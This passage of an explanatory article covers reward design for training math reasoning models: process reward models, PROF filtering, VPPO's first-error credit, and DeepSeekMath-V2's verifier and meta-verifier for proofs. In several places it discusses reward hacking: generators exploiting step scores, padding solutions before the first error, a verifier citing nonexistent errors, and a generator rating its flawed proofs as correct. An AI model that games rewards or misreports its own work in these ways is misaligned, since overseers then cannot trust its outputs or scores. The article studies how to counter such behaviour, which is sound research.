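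Step rewards are meant to stop the generator from learning bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. Ye and colleagues sampled 2,000 solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to check the reasoning. Claude found flaws in 26.3% of the solutions with right answers. Discarding the half of these right-answer solutions with the lowest step scores removed 65.9% of the flawed ones, only moderately better than the 50% expected from discarding half at random. About 18% of the remaining solutions were flawed, so the generator would still learn from a lot of bad reasoning.

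Ye and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Cheng and colleagues had measured these models at 33.5% and 39.5% on the same five problem sets, but sampled answers differently. PROF improved both final answers and reasoning compared with GRPO on final answers alone, with an advantage of almost two percentage points when both methods used the same amount of computation. PROF also worked with a weaker 1.5-billion-parameter PRM. This makes sense if filtering only needs the PRM to be right more often than not, whereas training a generator to maximise the scores pushes it towards cases where the PRM is wrong.

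A more direct way to combine the two signals is to add the average step score to the outcome reward, as Zou and colleagues did with ReasonFlux-PRM. Ye and colleagues warn that this can still lead to reward hacking, because a high PRM score raises a solution's reward even when its answer is wrong. Adding the average also gives every token in a solution the same reward, which discards the PRM's information about where the error is.

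In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) present VPPO, a method that uses the PRM only to find the first wrong step in solutions with wrong answers. Tokens in a solution with a correct answer get a value of 1. In a solution with a wrong answer, tokens before the first error get a smaller value α, and tokens from the error onwards get 0. VPPO then subtracts the group's average value to get the advantages.

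Suppose the generator writes four solutions to the fraction problem, and every wrong one has the bracket error in step 5 of 6. The advantages below assume α = 0.5 and steps of equal length. For simplicity, the final-answer rows omit GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

| Group and reward | Right solutions | Steps 1 to 4 of wrong solutions | Steps 5 and 6 of wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
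| Two right, two wrong: final answers | +0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Two right, two wrong: VPPO | +0.33 | −0.17 | −0.67 |
| All wrong: final answers | none | 0 | 0 |
| All wrong: VPPO | none | +0.17 | −0.33 |

VPPO shifts most of the penalty to the incorrect steps. For more capable generators, Liu and colleagues also replace negative advantages before the first error with zero, so that training never discourages correct opening steps. The last two rows matter most for a weak generator. When every attempt fails, final answers provide no training signal, but VPPO still encourages the correct opening steps and discourages the error.

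Among 3,000 wrong solutions, 88% began with at least one correct step, and the correct opening made up 34% of the steps on average. Liu and colleagues also tested whether continuing from such openings helps a model solve problems it otherwise fails. On eight of the 30 problems from AIME 2025, all 32 of the model's attempts failed, but at least one succeeded when the model continued from the correct opening of a failed attempt.

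That result is less impressive than it sounds because the second test allowed many more attempts. With up to 32 openings and 32 continuations of each, the model could have 1,024 attempts at a problem. A model that solves a problem on 0.2% of attempts has a 6% chance of solving it at least once in 32 attempts and an 87% chance in 1,024, even if the openings don't help.

Liu and colleagues trained three newer Qwen models: the base versions of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, and Qwen3-4B with its long thinking mode turned off. VPPO beat both final-answer rewards and earlier PRM methods. It improved single-attempt accuracy and the share of problems solved at least once in several attempts, which GRPO had not raised in DeepSeekMath. The second improvement may have come from preserving promising but unfinished approaches. A generator that can't solve a problem could still earn credit by padding its solution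 with harmless lines before the first error. But a correct solution always has a higher value as long as α is below 1, so the incentive to pad should fade once the generator starts to succeed.

### Proofs, where there is no final answer to check

All these methods can use a known answer, which a proof doesn't have. The task is to show that a statement is true, so the reward has to come from judging the reasoning. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier to do this at DeepSeek, which had dropped PRMs from R1. They argue that final-answer rewards had brought models close to the maximum score on competitions such as AIME but left them poor at proofs. Those models often accepted proofs with obvious flaws.

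The verifier is a language model that writes an analysis of a proof and then gives the whole proof a single score. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a sound proof with small gaps gets 0.5, and a proof with a fatal flaw gets 0. Mathematicians scored an initial set of proofs, and the verifier was trained on these by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 minus the difference between its score and the mathematicians' score.

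This is outcome supervision by the definitions used so far, because each label covers a whole solution. But the label depends on whether every step is valid rather than on the conclusion, as with the outcome labels that the large PRM supplied in OpenAI's small-scale experiment. The verifier has to find the errors, but nobody has to divide the proof into steps or label each one, which avoids the first difficulty that DeepSeek had reported.

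A verifier rewarded only for its score could give a flawed proof the right score of 0 while describing an error that wasn't there. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second judge, called a meta-verifier, to check whether the reported problems exist and justify the score. The verifier's reward then depended on both the accuracy of its score and the meta-verifier's assessment. The average quality of the verifier's analyses, as rated by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores.

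The generator trains on the verifier's scores and must also assess its own proof. At first, when prompted to write and assess a proof in a single response, it tended to label the proof correct even when the verifier could easily find faults. The team therefore weighted the reward 0.76 for the proof's score and 0.24 for the accuracy of the self-assessment. The table shows the resulting rewards, assuming the meta-verifier gives the written assessment full marks.

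| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

Admitting a flaw always earns a higher reward than hiding it, and fixing it earns an even higher one. In practice, the gap between admitting and hiding would be wider, since the meta-verifier should object to an assessment that overlooks a real flaw.

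In each round, Shao and colleagues train the verifier first, then use it as the starting point for the new generator. As the generator improves, its mistakes become harder to find, and training the verifier requires new labels for them. Shao and colleagues produce these labels by having the verifier analyse each proof many times. If enough analyses report a serious problem and the meta-verifier confirms it, the proof gets the low score. If no analysis finds a valid problem, the proof gets a 1. The researchers send unclear cases to human experts or drop them from the dataset. In the last two rounds, this process replaced human labelling entirely.

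Repeated checking can catch errors that a single check usually misses. If one analysis finds a subtle flaw 10% of the time, at least one of 64 independent analyses will find it 99.9% of the time. But a proof whose flaw the verifier can never detect would enter the training data with a perfect score. In the team's spot checks, the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgment, which suggests that such proofs were uncommon on these problems.

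With a large amount of computation at test time, the final model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. For each problem, it kept a pool of candidate proofs, checked each one 64 times and rewrote the best ones for up to 16 rounds. Mathematicians graded the results.

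These scores show that a learned verifier of reasoning can train a very capable generator without ruining it, which the R1 team had doubted PRMs could do. They don't show how much the verifier contributed, because there is no comparison with the same base model trained on a different reward. Another test, in which the model beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 problems, is weaker evidence because DeepSeek's own verifier graded the proofs, and only DeepSeek's model had been trained to score well with it.
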